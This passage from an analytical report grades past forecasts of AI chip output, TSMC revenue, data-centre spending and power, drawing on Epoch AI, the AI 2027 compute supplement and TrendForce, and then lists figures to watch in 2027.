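In October 2026, TSMC expected its dollar revenue to grow by 44% that year, while Shi's figures imply growth of 14%. Growth of 44% from his 2025 figure would bring revenue to $164 billion, so TSMC should pass his 2027 forecast a year early. His forecast of TSMC's 2026 capital spending was about 27% below the $60–64 billion that TSMC now plans.

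Shi's AI revenue forecast is harder to score because it depends on which chips count as AI. But his forecast of 27% growth in 2026 looks far too low, since demand for CoWoS wafers that year is about twice TSMC's 2025 supply. He expected growth to speed up only after 2027, with Nvidia's Rubin Ultra.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that chip supply would allow by 2030. Its calculation combined both methods:

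1. Packaging and HBM had recently been growing by 30–100% a year, and suppliers planned something similar.
2. TSMC expected AI server demand to grow by 50% a year. Epoch AI allowed for price rises and reduced this to about 35% in volume. A similar adjustment cut AMD's 70% to about 60%.
3. Epoch AI therefore assumed that output of GPU dies would grow by 30–100% a year, and that GPUs would take around 20% of advanced wafers.
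4. One developer would own 10–40% of the world's chips and use about 80% of its share for training.

The median result was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run, with a range of 20 to 400 million. This is easily mistaken for a world total. If the developer owns a fifth of the world's chips, the total is

100 million ÷ (0.20 × 0.80) = 625 million H100-equivalents

By the end of 2025, sellers had delivered about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The total would have to double every year to reach 625 million by the end of 2030.

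So far the world is ahead of that pace. Epoch AI has measured 2.5-fold annual growth, and at that rate sales would rise from more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to at least 25 million in 2026. A second estimate uses shipments from the fourth quarter of 2025. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents that quarter, or 65.5% of the total, which implies 4.5 million for all the companies *Ranked* counts. Extending the same growth rate from there gives 33 million for 2026. Cumulative deliveries would then be 45 to 53 million by the end of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier.

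CoWoS capacity rose by about 87% in 2025 and should rise by about 86% in 2026, near the top of Epoch AI's range. The range covered almost any outcome short of a slump, so growth falling within it is weak evidence of forecasting skill. The wide range was still useful, because anyone who planned around the 35% figure would have badly underestimated growth.

Epoch AI's study correctly identified packaging and HBM as the limits for 2025, judging by its later estimates. Its wafer forecast was less accurate. Epoch AI thought GPU makers might eventually outbid Apple and others for TSMC's most advanced lines, but left this out of its main forecast. By 2026, AI chips were already displacing phone chips from TSMC's 3 nm lines.

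The study also projected that advanced wafer output would grow by only 5–20% a year. Its central estimate for TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm capacity in early 2024 was 2.2 million wafers a year. Epoch AI's more recent figures imply about 3.4 million from TSMC in 2025, which is above the level that two full years of 20% growth would have reached.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. For its supplement on computing, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, multiplied growth in the amount of chip area produced by growth in the performance of each unit of area:

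1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.2 times a year

The 1.65 estimate is based on capacity. Dean expected packaging and HBM production to double each year, then lowered that rate because newer chips are harder to make. The 1.35 extends a historical trend. The forecast covers each year to 2027.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity made, millions of H100-equivalents | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Total available, millions of H100-equivalents | 18 | 40 | 100 |
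| Spending on AI data centres | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Power needed by AI data centres | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

The computing figures have held up very well. For the end of 2025, Dean's forecast of 18 million lies between Epoch AI's estimates of 20 million sold and 16 million running. Output of 25 million in 2026 is at the bottom of the 25–33 million range. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, 37 to 42 million will be running at the end of 2026, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million.

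Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will total about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, about $400 billion more than Dean forecast for that year and a level Dean expected in 2027. Dean's figures for 2026 work out to $24,000 of spending per H100-equivalent, while $1 trillion spread over 25–33 million H100-equivalents works out to $30,000–40,000 each. Definitions of AI investment differ, but probably not by enough to explain the $400 billion gap.

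Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's position in AI, puts the power of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, twice Dean's figure for 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of over 10 gigawatts for the chips alone suggests just over 20 gigawatts for whole sites, so Dean's figure was too low by either estimate.

Dean also thought a wafer shortage very unlikely before 2028, because AI chips would need no more than about 40% of TSMC's combined 5 nm and 3 nm capacity by 2027. That percentage is close to the 2027 forecast, in which accelerators use about 42% of the combined supply if 5 nm supply stays at its 2025 level. But almost all of those accelerators will use 3 nm, where they need 79% of the supply, so the shortage doesn't show up in the combined figure.

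Dean's 2027 forecast of 60 million H100 equivalents is the hardest to judge. The capacity-based forecast is about 110 million in 8-bit work and 70 million in 16-bit work. Dean expected a Rubin GPU to match six H100s in 16-bit work, but it matches about four. So if output exceeds Dean's forecast, it will be because of the number of chips and their 8-bit speed.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that compute growth was mostly on pace, while progress across all the scenario's quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. A second grading, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), raised the overall pace to 70–90% but dropped the compute predictions for late 2025, so the increase isn't further evidence for the chip forecast.

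The group has lowered its forecast for supply after 2027. In 2025 it forecast 435 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, but its newer figure is 300 gigawatts, according to a draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Europe 2031 expects the same slowdown, with annual growth falling from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography. The current capacity-based forecast adds about 270 gigawatts outside China between 2027 and 2030, which is broadly consistent with the 300-gigawatt figure. But the agreement comes partly from shared evidence, because Europe 2031 checks its projection against Dylan Patel's count of EUV machines.

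### Which way each method errs

Spending-based forecasts have underestimated spending, but converting the correct spending into chips at a fixed price would have overestimated the number of chips. If a forecaster in October 2025 had known that capex would grow by 106%, and had assumed constant prices and budget shares, they would have predicted about twice as many AI servers. Shipments are growing by about 32%, so the mistaken forecast of 24% capex growth would have given a better answer. For accelerators, which are growing by perhaps 60%, the 24% figure would have been too low by about as much as the 106% figure would have been too high.

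Analysts' budget forecasts will probably keep rising, but by less. If forecasters used all the available information, they would lower their estimates about as often as they raised them. TrendForce raised its 2026 figure five times in a row, which suggests it follows companies' guidance and waits for them to raise it. This is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than five separate misses would be, because all five revisions came during the same boom.

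Assuming the same error again would also give an implausible result. If TrendForce's forecast of 60% growth for 2027 were as far off as its first forecast for 2026, the nine companies would spend about $2.5 trillion. ICICI already expects the five largest American companies to spend more than their operating cash flow that year, so the group would need an enormous amount of outside finance. TrendForce's latest forecast already includes higher server prices and advance payments. UDN's *2027科技產業大預測／全球AI server出貨量年增36% 增幅優於2026年* reports that TrendForce kept the 60% figure in early November.

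Capacity-based forecasts have been too low mainly when they extended suppliers' plans several years ahead. TSMC expanded packaging faster than it had announced, and some wafers went to accelerators instead of other products. There is less scope for such surprises in 2027 because much of the necessary equipment has to arrive by the summer. Forecasts for that year could plausibly be too high or too low, and a delay at one supplier could affect output more than a new expansion plan.

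Past errors are a poor guide to whether forecasts for 2029 and 2030 will be too high or too low, because the earlier forecasts all date from years when buyers wanted more than suppliers could make. Memory makers stopped building factories during the 2023 slump, and a forecast that assumes steady expansion would not account for another such halt.

### What to watch in 2027

Both methods give about 24 to 26 million accelerators for 2027, so the most informative figures are ones that separate spending from unit counts or show plans for 2028.

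| Figure | When to expect it | Value consistent with the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's capex plan for 2027 | January | about $90 billion |
| 2027 capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Late January and February | about $1.17 trillion |
| Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to April | May | about $150 billion |
| Computing capacity sold in the first quarter | Mid-2027 | about 20 million H100-equivalents |
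| Average HBM price | Throughout the year | about $3.70 per gigabit |

The cloud companies' guidance will be the first direct test of the spending-based forecast. The $1.17 trillion figure is based on the four companies' spending growing by 60%, the same rate as the total for all nine. Guidance well below $1 trillion would mean that TrendForce's budget is too large, unless Oracle and the Chinese companies make up the difference. Higher guidance would be weak evidence about chip output until the companies explain how much of the increase is due to prices.

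Nvidia's revenue has the same limitation. Its price rises take effect in the quarter to April, so revenue of $150 billion could reflect more GPUs or higher prices. Epoch AI's chip counts can't show which, because they start from the same revenue. It would be much better evidence if Nvidia released a new statement of how many Blackwell and Rubin GPUs it has shipped. Customs records may also help. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a database that uses them to estimate where accelerators end up.

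Epoch AI's sales data are more useful for checking the total in H100-equivalents. First-quarter sales would be about 14 million at the past growth rate, but would probably need to be about 20 million for the year's total to reach 110 million. Epoch AI's error ranges are wide, so only a result far from one of those values would distinguish between them. Epoch AI has published component estimates only up to the end of 2025, and an update for 2026 would show whether packaging or memory had spare capacity.

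If HBM prices fell while TSMC's packaging and 3 nm lines stayed full, that would be an early sign that memory no longer limited accelerator output, and the $25,000 average price in the spending-based forecast would probably be too high.

Around June, TSMC usually settles how much packaging each customer will get the following year, so estimates of the 2028 split between Nvidia, Google and the others will be much more reliable after that month. If the cloud companies hold back their spending in February but their chip designers still reserve 40% more packaging for 2028, at least one group will have to change its plans.
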